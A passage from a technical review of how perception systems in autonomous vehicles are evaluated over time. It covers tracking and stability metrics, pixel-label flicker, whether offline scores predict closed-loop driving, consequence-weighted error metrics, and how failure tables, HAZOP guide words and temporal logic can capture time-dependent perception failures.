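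Wang and colleagues tested eleven detectors on recordings from Waymo's cars, and in their published scores for vehicles, more accurate detectors tend to be more stable. The correlation between the Stability Index and average precision (weighted by heading accuracy) is 0.83 across the eleven detectors. The correlation between the index and MOTA, a tracking score, is 0.95 across the ten detectors for which they report MOTA. They nevertheless reported no evident correlation between stability and accuracy, and the two rankings do differ in places. TransFusion, which adds camera images to lidar, had the highest accuracy for vehicles but only the seventh-highest stability.

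The researchers then trained a detector to make similar errors on the same object at different times. For vehicles, the stability index rose from 80.5 to 86.0 and accuracy from 73.7 to 74.5. For pedestrians, the index rose from 68.4 to 73.1, but accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.8, a loss that reporting only stability would have hidden.

### Scores for whole tracks

Tracking metrics also count identity switches, which occur when a correct detection of an object has a different identity from the object's previous correct detection. Fragmentation counts how often tracking of an object stops and later resumes.

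MOTA (Multiple Object Tracking Accuracy) combines identity switches with detection errors:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / number of labelled boxes

IDF1 pairs each real object with at most one track for the whole video. It then counts the boxes that agree with this pairing (T), the labelled boxes left over (M) and the tracker's boxes left over (F):

IDF1 = T / (T + M/2 + F/2)

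HOTA (Higher Order Tracking Accuracy), which Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, proposed as a replacement for both, gives equal weight to detection and identity:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false detections. AssA compares the track of each correct detection with the real object's whole path. The number of frames in which the two match is divided by the number of boxes that belong to either, counting matched boxes once, and AssA is the average of this ratio over all correct detections. The final score is an average over 19 overlap thresholds.

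Suppose a tracker reports the pedestrian only in frames where the detector finds them. It keeps the pedestrian's identity through a single missed frame but assigns a new one after the one-second gap. With perfect boxes, the scores are:

| Metric | Scattered misses | One block |
|---|---|---|
| Identity switches | 0 | 1 |
| Fragmentation | 10 | 1 |
| MOTA | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| IDF1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| HOTA | 0.67 | 0.47 |

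The scattered misses score better on MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA here, but only because the identity changed after the block. If the tracker had restored the old identity, both columns would show the same scores. The metrics count missed frames but don't measure how long the pedestrian was continuously missed.

Luiten and colleagues showed that identity errors have little effect on MOTA. For the ten best trackers on a common benchmark in 2020, detection errors outnumbered identity switches by about 100 to 1 on average. MOTA also depends on the frame rate. In one of their examples, a tracker with a single identity switch scored 0.99 at 40 frames a second and 0.90 at 4, although it behaved identically. HOTA was the same at both rates.

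HOTA ignores fragmentation by design. It also uses the whole video, so a later identity change lowers the score of an earlier detection. Luiten and colleagues therefore proposed an online version that uses only past frames and another that accounts for fragmentation. The fragmentation version doesn't solve the problem in the 30-frame example. If both trackers keep the pedestrian's identity, it gives 0.37 for the scattered misses and 0.56 for the block, because long unbroken stretches of tracking raise the score.

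### Metrics in seconds

The driving dataset *nuScenes* (2019) introduced two metrics that, unlike these scores, measure time. Track initialisation duration is the time from the start of an object's labelled track to its first detection. Longest gap duration is the longest period without a detection. If the system never tracks the object, both equal the full duration of the labelled track. *nuScenes* argued that many short interruptions may be more acceptable for a car than losing an object for several seconds.

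Longest gap duration separates the two cases in the 30-frame example, giving 0.1 seconds for the scattered misses and 1.0 for the block. But at the dataset's rate of two labelled frames a second, the test would use only every fifth frame. Starting from the first frame, it would record the scattered misses as gaps of 0.5 seconds and the block as still 1.0. The metric also averages over all tracks, which can hide a dangerous case. If nine pedestrians have a longest gap of 0.1 seconds and a tenth has one of 5 seconds, the average is 0.59 seconds. A developer who has calculated the longest gap the car can tolerate needs to know what share of objects exceed it.

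A metric in seconds can still give the wrong behaviour a better score. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) uses the average length of unbroken, correct tracking, which in the example is 0.18 seconds for scattered misses and 1.0 second for the block. *MONCE Tracking Metrics* (2022) counts how many tracks of a given length contain no missed or false detection. The detector with the block passes for lengths of up to ten frames, while the one with scattered misses fails from the second frame. Both metrics measure how long tracking lasts but not how long the object is missing.

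### Labels on pixels

Some perception networks label every pixel as road, person, vehicle and so on, a task called segmentation. Comparing the same pixel in two frames would count movement as flicker, so researchers first warp one frame onto the next:

1. Estimate where each pixel of the first frame has moved in the second.
2. Move the first frame's labels to those positions.
3. Count the share of pixels whose moved label differs from the second frame's label, using only pixels visible in both frames.

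The third step requires finding hidden regions. For example, a pedestrian who walks on uncovers road that has no counterpart in the previous frame. A common test follows each pixel forward to the next frame and then back, and excludes it if it doesn't return to where it started. *SolarRenderer* (2026), a video rendering paper, uses this test when measuring flicker in brightness. According to *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026), a video coding paper, scene motion would otherwise dominate the measure.

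The excluded pixels tend to lie along the edges of moving objects, where an error in a pedestrian's outline would also appear, so a low flicker score may leave out the most important part of the image. *Neural Image Space Tessellation effect* (2026) reports the share of pixels left after the exclusion, which at least shows how much of the image the score covers.

Errors in the motion estimate also look like flicker. Suppose a person is 20 pixels wide and 50 tall, and the network labels them perfectly in both frames. If the motion estimate is off by two pixels sideways, the warped region overlaps the new one with an IoU of 0.82. For a person ten times as large in each direction, the IoU would be 0.98, so the measure is least reliable for distant people. *Dream4D* (2025) avoids motion estimates because artefacts in generated video can make them inaccurate. It compares general image features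 of neighbouring frames instead, but this doesn't show whether a particular label changed.

*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* warped frames of drone video using measured depth and the known camera position. This works well for buildings and roads, but moving objects need a separate motion estimate. Without warping, 29 percent of pixels changed label between sampled frames for one method based on the Segment Anything Model, compared with 25 percent for SegFormer and 16 percent for SegEarth-OV. The earlier figure of 30 percent was also for SegEarth-OV without warping, but averaged over five scenes. Flicker scores from different set-ups therefore can't be compared directly, even for the same model.

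Another measure takes the pixels whose true label stays the same throughout a window of n frames and gives the share that the network labels correctly in all n. If each pixel is wrong in 2 percent of frames at random, 85 percent pass for a window of eight frames and 72 percent for sixteen. If the same 2 percent of pixels are always wrong, 98 percent pass for both window lengths. This measure also gives higher scores when errors stay in one place. For the two pedestrian detectors, with a window of three frames, it gives zero for scattered misses and 57 percent for misses in a block.

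### How a score can mislead

Most stability metrics don't penalise constant errors. If a box is always a metre too far to the left but still matches its object, it gets a perfect score on both centre-position error and the Stability Index. Zhang and Wang accepted this because accuracy scores already penalise a constant offset. Both metrics also leave out false objects, since they start from labelled ones. Kaul and colleagues describe a tracker that kept a false object for 19 seconds, about 20 metres ahead of a car. Neither metric would register that object, whether it stayed in place or flickered on and off.

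Smoothing improves several scores even though it adds delay. In the 30-frame example, suppose a filter reports the pedestrian only if the detector found them in at least three of the last five frames. When the misses are scattered, the filter reports the pedestrian in every frame from frame 4 on. Recall rises from 67 to 90 percent, and the fragment error falls from 0.69 to 0.03. But the first report comes 0.3 seconds later, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4 metres in that time. When the misses come in one block, the filter delays the gap by two frames and doesn't shorten it.

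Imprecise labels can also make a steady detector look unstable, because people who draw boxes frame by frame don't place them identically. If the detected and labelled boxes vary independently, the measured variation is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two variations. A detector that varies by 3 percent of the object's width, scored against labels that vary by 4 percent, appears to vary by 5 percent, and a perfectly steady detector appears to vary by 4 percent. A team can estimate the labels' share by having two people label the same frames.

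The scoring software can contain errors too. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) found one in the official evaluation code of JRDB, a dataset that a robot recorded among pedestrians. The code calculated the vertical overlap of two boxes as the height that encloses both instead of the height they share, which inflated the HOTA scores.

A direct way to test a metric is to damage a good output and see whether the score falls. Mao and colleagues suppressed the first five detections of each object. Mean average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while the average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. *PROVE* (2026) describes a similar test in video editing, in which researchers removed frames or replaced them with distant ones. Two widely used consistency scores barely changed and even tended to rise. Both scores average over the whole image, although the edited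 region is small. A perception score for a whole street scene can have the same problem, since a distant person covering 1,000 pixels makes up only 0.1 percent of a one-megapixel image.

### What trackers score in 2026

Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados gave seven trackers, including their own PedRefTrack, the same detections on 27 JRDB recordings, so any difference in the results comes from the trackers. They selected gaps in detection that followed at least half a second of continuous detection. For each gap, they checked whether the tracker reported the pedestrian in the right place with the same identity throughout, and whether it gave the pedestrian the old identity when detections resumed.

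| Tracker | HOTA | Correct throughout a 1.0 s gap | Old identity restored after 1.5 s | Median frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PedRefTrack | 29.7 | 37% | 70% | 75 |
| Fast-Poly | 27.5 | Under 1% | 56% | 29 |
| AB3DMOT | 26.8 | Under 1% | Under 5% | 10 |
| SimpleTrack | 26.5 | 45% | 50% | 2 |
| CBMOT | 26.5 | Under 1% | 42% | 315 |
| ELPTNet | 24.5 | Under 1% | Under 5% | 164 |
| GNN-PMB | 24.3 | Under 1% | Under 5% | 7 |

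AB3DMOT and SimpleTrack differ by only 0.3 points in HOTA, but SimpleTrack bridged nearly half of the one-second gaps and AB3DMOT almost none. On the small onboard computer used in the test, SimpleTrack was far too slow for a sensor that delivers ten frames a second. The gap results don't account for this delay.

Part of the difference comes from the trackers' settings. The researchers tuned each tracker for the highest HOTA and let it predict through gaps only as long as this didn't lower the score. Like average precision, HOTA penalises outdated boxes, so tuning for HOTA can make a tracker stop reporting a person the car still needs to avoid. Fast-Poly stopped reporting pedestrians early but kept their identities in memory, so it could restore more than half of them.

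Given the pedestrians' true identities and movements, PedRefTrack bridged 87 percent of the one-second gaps. Better matching and motion prediction could therefore help considerably.

The trackers also had trouble with new pedestrians. Half a second after first detection, they had established a stable track, meaning one that was correct for the following second, for only 39 to 56 percent of them. After 0.2 seconds, Fast-Poly had stable tracks for 45 percent and PedRefTrack for 29 percent, but by 0.4 seconds both had reached about 47 percent. These results come from one detector and one dataset of people walking near a robot, so they may not apply to road traffic.

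### Which metric answers which safety question

Safety standards have left much of this choice to developers. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) examined a draft of UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*. The draft required manufacturers to support a claim of acceptable perception with at least the rates of missed and false detections. Other metrics were optional, so a manufacturer could meet this minimum with rates that don't distinguish scattered misses from a one-second gap in detection.

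The metrics in the table still treat all objects alike, and weighing errors by their effect on driving is a separate step.

| Safety question | Suitable metric | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How long can the system lose an object? | Share of objects whose longest gap exceeds the car's limit, in seconds | Needs labels at nearly the sensor's frame rate |
| How soon can the planner use a new object? | Time until a stable track, at a fixed rate of false detections | The first detection alone gives no velocity |
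| Does the object's history survive a gap? | Share of identities restored, by length of gap | Doesn't show whether the planner had a position during the gap |
| Will a jumping box create a false velocity? | Change in the centre's error between frames, in metres per second | Includes noise in the labels |
| How long does a false object last? | Duration of each false track, in seconds | Needs complete labels, or real objects will count as false |
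| Does the drivable area flicker? | Share of pixels that change label after warping, by class and distance | Unreliable at the edges of moving objects |
| Can label changes disrupt path prediction? | Label changes per object per second | Doesn't show how the tracker responds to a change |

The last question needs a separate count because the standard tracking scores treat each class separately or ignore labels. In the Tempe crash, the software kept changing the pedestrian's label, but neither approach would have shown this. A test that ignored labels might have found no gap, while a test for the class "pedestrian" would have found one gap of 5.6 seconds, since the software never gave her that label.

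## Do per-frame scores predict how the closed loop behaves?

Detection and stability scores measure a perception system's output, but a developer also needs to know how a car will drive with that system. In simulated drives, per-frame scores have ranked detectors fairly well. They are much less reliable for ranking planners, and a developer can't use them to identify which errors will cause a crash.

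### Driving with chosen errors

One way to link perception errors to driving is to choose the errors and watch what the car does. In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) did this with Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator. They replaced Apollo's perception with a perception error model, which takes the true list of objects from the simulator, adds errors and passes the result to the planner.

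To create missed detections, they used a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed". If a is the chance that a missed object reappears in the next frame, and b is the chance that a detected object disappears, then

share of frames missed = b / (a + b)

average gap = 1 / a frames

The two quantities can therefore vary separately. In this example, both detectors run at ten frames a second and find the object in 75 percent of frames.

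| a | b | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.2 s |
| 0.05 | 0.0167 | 2 s |

In the simulation, the car approached a slower vehicle and followed it to a red light. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75 percent and then stopped rising. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more. When gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

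The 75 percent figure depends on Apollo's planner and on this scenario, so it can't be taken as a safe detection rate in general. A low detection rate tends to produce longer gaps between detections, which may explain why the rate mattered at all.

A second scenario gave the opposite result for short interruptions. The software detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50 percent per frame, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity and did not brake, much as in the Tempe crash. It needed the velocity to predict that the pedestrian would enter the car's path. The vehicle ahead was already in the path, so its position was enough.

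*PEM* instead fitted its error model to real data. It ran Apollo's perception on nuScenes recordings and estimated miss probabilities and position errors separately for each area around the car and each level of visibility. It then simulated 500 drives for each combination of three sensor set-ups and three scenarios.

The car detected a jaywalking pedestrian at similar rates with a camera alone, lidar alone, or lidar combined with other sensors. But it came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 percent of runs with only the camera, and never did with either lidar set-up. The researchers traced the difference to the camera's large position errors, which kept the software from predicting a collision.

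In the 2020 experiments, random position errors had made little difference to safety. This may be because those errors averaged to zero, while the fitted errors could include a constant offset, which a planner can't average out.

### Offline scores and driving quality

An early study, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018), also compared offline scores with closed-loop results, using a range of networks trained to drive in a simulator. The networks' mean squared error on recorded drives correlated very weakly with how well they drove. Other offline measures correlated more than 60 percent better.

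Two networks with the same mean squared error can drive very differently. Suppose each steers a car at 10 metres per second and is tested on 1,000 frames, at ten frames a second. The first is wrong by 1 degree in every frame, alternating between left and right. The second steers 10 degrees too far left for ten frames in a row and is perfect in the rest. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but the first car barely leaves its line, while the second moves about 3 metres sideways in one second.

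For detectors, the evidence suggests that per-frame scores predict closed-loop driving performance. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) connected 16 detectors to the same driving software in the CARLA simulator. All the offline detection scores correlated highly with driving results. The correlation was 0.85 for the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines average precision with errors in position, velocity and other properties.

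This is compatible with the finding about gaps. A detector that misses fewer objects probably also has fewer long gaps, so either measure can rank detectors of very different quality. The study also averaged each detector's results over 36 routes. A developer can use such a correlation to choose a detector, but not to predict whether it will lose a pedestrian at a critical moment.

The evidence on planners is less favourable. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested driving networks in more simulated towns and on more measures of driving than earlier work, and found even weaker correlations between per-frame scores and closed-loop behaviour. Giving more weight to errors made when the network was uncertain raised the correlation by 13 percent in CARLA.

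Offline scores work better when they check a plan against driving rules instead of measuring its distance from what a human driver did. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, introduced a score of this kind for a four-second plan:

score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12

N is 1 if the plan causes no collision, and D is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area. T stands for keeping enough time to a possible collision, C for comfort and P for progress. A collision therefore reduces the whole score to zero, however good the rest of the plan is. (N can also be ½ for some collisions.)

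*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners tested both on NAVSIM and in closed loop on Bench2Drive. For eight planners, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. For seven planners with a distance-based error, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 between that error and the driving score, but the values in its table give −0.14. With only seven planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

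Eight planners are also too few to estimate the stronger correlation precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The planners differed in sensors and network size, and the same planner's scores can differ by about 5 points between repeated Bench2Drive runs.

One planner, SafeDrive, had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but ranked only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the closed-loop ranking mainly to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the version of the Bench2Drive score used in this comparison omits those penalties, so the cause is still unclear.

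Comparing versions of one planner avoids many of these differences. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) gave their planner less detail from a top-down grid of the car's surroundings. They removed the outer parts of the grid on both sides and merged neighbouring cells into blocks.

| Grid given to the planner | Open-loop error | Routes completed successfully |
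|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.45 m | 36% |
| Sides removed | 1.53 m | 42% |
| Sides removed, blocks of 2 × 2 cells | 1.43 m | 48% |
| Sides removed, blocks of 4 × 4 cells | 1.43 m | 57% |
| Sides removed, blocks of 5 × 5 cells | 1.73 m | 41% |

The best version completed 57 percent of routes and the full-grid version 36 percent, but their open-loop errors differed by just 2 centimetres. Holtz and colleagues suspect that with the full grid, the planner had learned to rely on irrelevant landmarks that accompanied the right action in the training data. Relying on them hardly affects the average error on recordings similar to the training data, but can cause serious mistakes when the planner drives the car.

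### How small errors compound

A planner that learns by imitation trains on the situations a human driver met. A small mistake may put the car somewhere the human never was, such as half a metre too close to the kerb. The planner has no examples from there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Open-loop evaluation misses this because the car is back in the human's position at every recorded frame, whatever the planner chose in the last one.

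Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. In situations the human would meet, the planner chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step. A run has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (good) and 1 (bad).
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε.
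3. In the worst case, the planner never recovers, so every step from the mistake to the end of the run costs 1.
4. Adding up all possible starting points gives an expected cost of at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1) / 2.

If the planner always recovers within k steps, each mistake causes at most k steps of bad driving. The limit becomes εTk, which grows only in proportion to the length of the run. The table gives both limits, in seconds of bad driving, for an illustrative planner that makes ten decisions a second, with ε = 0.0001.

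| Length of run | Limit without recovery | Limit with recovery within 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.8 s | 0.12 s |
| 2 minutes | 7.2 s | 0.24 s |

The result without recovery is an upper limit, not a forecast. It assumes that ε is measured in situations the human driver encountered and that nothing brings the car back after a mistake. The second assumption is false for a car that steers back toward the centre of its lane, provided that the planner still works from where the car has drifted.

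*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to test this without a full simulation. The planner first makes a four-second plan from a recorded scene. It then plans again from artificial camera images, rendered in advance for positions around where the human driver ended up, up to 2 metres to either side. Results from positions close to the end of the planner's first plan count most.

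For one camera-based planner, the planning score fell from 61.0 on images rendered at the original positions to 44.2 on images rendered at the new ones. Its perception score barely changed, from 37.6 to 36.9. Cao and colleagues concluded that the planner was sensitive to the unfamiliar positions, and that worse perception was not the main reason for the drop.

Some of the new positions are also harder to drive from. A rule-based planner with perfect information about its surroundings saw its score for staying within the drivable area fall from 98.8 to 90.6. The camera-based planner's score fell only slightly more, from 79.5 to 70.2.

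Adding the second stage raised the test's correlation with closed-loop results across 83 planners to 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the best single-stage score. The test needed an average of 13 plans per scene, instead of the 80 in a full simulation. But all 83 planners received the true positions of other road users, so the correlation doesn't show how perception errors affect driving.

Developers can also train a planner to correct deviations. To teach their planner this, Holtz and colleagues randomly shifted the assumed camera positions during training.

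Perception errors can build up even if the planner never encounters an unfamiliar situation. In the earlier example of a car braking behind a stopped vehicle, the planner used simple rules that worked at any distance. The gap in detection was dangerous because the car used up its stopping distance in the meantime.

### Why most brief errors do no harm

A planner that replans ten times a second can correct most errors before they matter. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second has to stop within 60 metres. If the detector misses the obstacle for one frame and the car keeps its speed, the deceleration it needs rises only from 3.3 to 3.4 m/s². At this distance, the car would fail to stop in time only if the detector missed the obstacle for much longer.

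False objects, too, often have to last a while to cause a crash. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, considered a car on a German motorway that brakes hard for an object that isn't there. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm would lead to a severe rear-end collision only if the vehicle behind was less than 20 metres away.

Fault injection, in which researchers corrupt values inside a running system, supports this view. In *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu with a tool called DriveFI. Several weeks of random injections produced no safety-critical faults. When DriveFI used a learned model to choose which faults to inject and when, it found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours.

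Most of the brief faults were harmless, but testing only random ones would have missed hundreds of harmful faults. The tool injected computing faults, which differ from a detector's mistakes because a corrupted value usually disappears at the next computation, while a detector's mistake can persist as the car approaches the object.

### Weighing errors by their consequences

If most errors are harmless, a better score would count only those that could change what happens. Kaul and colleagues describe one such metric, PKL (planner KL-divergence), which measures how much a planner's output changes when it receives the detected objects instead of the true ones. A missed car that doesn't change the plan doesn't affect the score. But the score depends on the chosen planner and has no physical unit, so a developer can't easily tell how dangerous a particular error is.

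Oboril and colleagues instead estimate the rate of collisions for the whole vehicle:

collision rate = rate of perception errors × probability of a dangerous situation

A situation counts as dangerous if a perception error in it would cause a collision. Cars following others in their lane on German motorways spend an estimated 19.9 percent of the time in such situations, based on drone recordings. To match human drivers, who have a severe accident about once in 100,000 hours on these roads, a system could therefore make at most one severe perception error in about 20,000 hours.

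The formula assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent, and it does not account for how long an error lasts. The researchers acknowledge that one miss lasting 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses lasting five frames each.

In their own test, on 1.4 hours of recorded city driving, a lidar detector had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as an error gives 12.1 errors an hour and, with the motorway probabilities, a severe collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once gives 2.1 errors an hour and a collision about every 2.3 hours. Neither estimate is realistic for a finished vehicle, since the detector was a research model and the calculation assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still.

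The effort-based metrics of Kaul and colleagues convert an error into the braking it could cause or require. For a false object, the deceleration in each frame is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the speed at which the car approaches the object, R is the distance to it and t is the reaction time. False Speed Reduction (FSR) multiplies the average deceleration by the duration of the error. Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the measure mentioned earlier for missed vehicles, the hardest braking the car would have needed at any point during the miss. A third metric gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

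Ranking systems by FSR can reverse their ranking by number of false tracks. On nuScenes, the AB3DMOT tracker produced fewer false car tracks than the CenterPoint system (36,239 against 40,172), but its false tracks had a higher total FSR (60,242 metres per second against 39,955), mainly because they lasted longer or required harder braking. On Argoverse 2, the order was the other way round.

Kaul and colleagues found that between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They recommend using the metrics to find cases worth examining, not to replace closed-loop tests.

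The highest FSR, from one false car track, was 200 metres per second (720 km/h), far more speed than any car could lose by braking. The car in a recording doesn't brake for the false object, so the calculation keeps adding braking after a real car would have finished slowing down.

| Metric | Does the length of an error count? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| PKL | Not within a single frame | Depends on the chosen planner |
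| Collision rate | Only as a number of frames | Treats scattered misses and one long gap alike |
| FSR, for false objects | Yes | Ignores that the car would have slowed down |
| MDR, for missed objects | No, only the worst moment counts | Includes many objects outside the car's path |

A one-frame miss at close range can therefore get the same MDR as a miss that lasts until the car reaches the object. The failure table's severity rating has a similar gap.

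### What simulation leaves out

Closed-loop simulation includes the car's response, but its results depend on which errors the researchers put in. The fitted model in *PEM* produces no false objects and doesn't account for weather or object size. *PEM* does not compare its results with a physical car.

It also underestimates persistent failures, because in a two-state Markov chain the chance that a gap continues doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. If gaps last five frames on average, only about 1 in 650 lasts 30 frames or more. The unusual vehicles mentioned earlier, which a detector may miss in every frame, don't fit this model. The model is also based on sparse nuScenes labels, which hide brief changes.

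Simulators that generate camera images don't have to model each perception error, but the images introduce errors of their own. When Cao and colleagues replaced real images with rendered ones from the same positions, the perception score fell from 46.0 to 37.6. The planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0, so the drop in perception had little effect on that planner. The simulated traffic was also simple, with other vehicles following the centre of their lanes and pedestrians repeating their recorded movements even if the car came toward them.

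Hoss and colleagues considered real-world tests essential because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to reproduce. *Sim2Val* (2025) compared simulation with the road directly. It replayed the first two seconds of events from road tests of a learned driving system, then simulated the next eight in closed loop. Measurements such as the distance to the nearest road user correlated highly between the real and simulated versions. But the events were intersections, bends and stops, so the agreement is little evidence of how well simulation would match the road when a detector loses a pedestrian for two seconds.

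## How can a hazard analysis be made to include time?

A failure table can account for time if each row describes a pattern of errors in a particular driving situation instead of one wrong output. The table below rewrites three ordinary rows this way. The entries are illustrative and assume a car that travels at 50 km/h, takes ten images a second and brakes at 7 m/s².

| Worksheet column | Label flicker | Late detection | Plan switching |
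|---|---|---|---|
| Before: failure mode | Detector labels a pedestrian as a bicycle | Detector output arrives late | Planner picks the wrong path |
| Before: final effect | Car hits the pedestrian | Car hits the pedestrian | Car hits an obstacle |
| After: failure mode | Label changes while a pedestrian walks toward the lane | Planner receives a new pedestrian more than 0.5 s after they come into view | Planner alternates between passing on the left and on the right |
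| Memory involved | Tracker discards past positions at each label change | Tracker waits for three detections in a row | Planner keeps no record of its last plan |
| Driving situation | Pedestrian will enter the lane less than 14 m ahead of the car | Pedestrian steps into the lane from behind a van, 25 m ahead | Obstacle 30 m ahead, with room on both sides |
| Limit | No label change once the car is within 33 m | Planner has the pedestrian within 0.5 s | At most 0.5 s in total on the less-used plan |
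| Closed-loop test | Simulate the crossing, change the label at different distances and record the impact speed | Let the simulated world continue during computing, with computing times from crowded scenes | Add realistic noise to the costs of both plans and count collisions |

The limit for label flicker is the sum of three distances. The car needs 13.8 metres to stop. It covers another 5.6 metres in the 0.4 seconds that the camera, detector, planner and brakes take to respond. After a label change, the tracker also needs about a second of new positions to estimate velocity reliably, which adds 13.9 metres. If the label changes when the car is closer than this limit, the software may not recognise that the pedestrian is crossing until they are in the lane. If the car is then 10 metres away, it hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h.

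In the late-detection case, a car 25 metres from the pedestrian must start braking within 0.8 seconds. The planner and brakes take 0.25 seconds of this, which leaves 0.55 seconds for the earlier stages.

In the plan-switching row, the car reaches the obstacle in 2.16 seconds. By then it has to move 1 metre aside, which takes one second on a single plan. Each second on the other plan uses up two seconds, because the car then has to undo the movement. So it can spend at most (2.16 − 1) / 2 = 0.58 seconds on the other plan.

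The new entries also make the ratings easier to justify. The team can base severity on the impact speed in the closed-loop test, and occurrence on how often the pattern appears per hour of recorded driving in that situation. The memory entry can also change the remedy. A team with only the old row for a wrong label would probably add training images, but with the new row it could instead change the tracker to keep a pedestrian's history when the label changes, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

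### Prompts that bring up time

Analysts still have to think of the time-dependent failures to list in the table. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts HAZOP's prompts, called guide words, to camera-based perception. Three of the paper's ten guide words concern time.

| Guide word | Meaning for perception |
|---|---|
| Early | The system identifies an object sooner than safety requires, and may respond unnecessarily |
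| Late | The system identifies an object later than safety requires |
| Intermittent | An object is present in some images but not others, or its label changes from image to image |

"Intermittent" is not a standard HAZOP word. Molloy and McDermid acknowledged that it could count as a special case of a missed object, but they added it so that analysts would consider it explicitly. They used the Tempe crash as an example of both "late" and "intermittent". (They wrote that the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but according to the NTSB its label at that moment was "bicycle".)

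Analysts apply the guide words to one scenario at a time. The worksheet has columns for the driving situation and the resulting safety requirements, but none for how long an error lasts or what the next component retains. Molloy and McDermid also dropped the standard guide words "before" and "after" because they were interested in what the system's picture of the world contained, not the order in which it identified the elements. The order of labels matters for a tracker that discards history, so an analyst has to add a question about it.

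In STPA, analysts ask about the timing of the vehicle's commands. For a command that lasts, such as braking, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) distinguishes starting too early or too late from stopping too soon or continuing too long. This separates a car that brakes late from one that brakes on time but releases the brake when the perception system changes an object's label.

The handbook's main example is an aircraft's automatic brakes. The analyst writes down the unsafe action, "brakes too late after touchdown", and then turns it into a requirement to brake within a set number of seconds. The handbook does not specify the number, so engineers have to work it out for their own system.

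The analyst then looks for causes. One cause in the *STPA Handbook* is a filter that delays the wheel-speed signal, so the brake controller doesn't register that the aircraft has landed. Another is a wheel-speed reading that momentarily drops to zero during anti-skid braking, so the controller treats the aircraft as already stopped. Stronger filtering would remove the false zero but lengthen the delay. A team that smooths out flicker in a perception system's output faces the same trade-off.

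The two sets of prompts work well together. A team can use STPA's questions to find that interrupting braking is dangerous, then use the guide words to look for the perception errors that would interrupt it.

### A limit that software can check

Suppose the team decides that the system must never lose a pedestrian within 40 metres for more than 0.5 seconds. To check this automatically on thousands of recordings, it needs a version with only one possible reading. Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements. Its symbol □ means "at every moment", and ◇ with a time range means "at some moment in this range". For every pedestrian p, the requirement is

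□ ( N(p) → ◇[0, 0.5 s] ( R(p) ∨ ¬N(p) ) )

N(p) means p is visible and within 40 metres, and R(p) means the system reports p. The arrow means "implies", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". In words, whenever a pedestrian is visible within 40 metres, at some moment in the next 0.5 seconds either the system reports them or they are no longer visible within 40 metres. At ten frames a second, the requirement fails if the system does not report such a pedestrian for six frames in a row while they remain visible and in range.

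The team also has to state which component's output the requirement covers. In the earlier example of hits and misses, the detector's output passes because it never missed more than five frames in a row, but the tracker's output fails because it had no confirmed track for six frames, from 13 to 18.

A check can also give a score instead of a pass or fail. *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application (Fainekos, Amor and colleagues, 2020), describes a method in which "at some moment" takes the highest value in its time range and "at every moment" takes the lowest value overall. Suppose R(p) requires a confidence above 0.6, and the highest confidence in three successive half-second windows is 0.75, 0.62 and 0.58. The margins are 0.15, 0.02 and −0.02, so the score is −0.02, a narrow failure. A team can use such scores to find recordings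 that only just passed.

### What monitors have found

Ordinary temporal logics work with a fixed set of signals, but the number of objects in a video changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (2018) therefore adds statements about every object in a frame.

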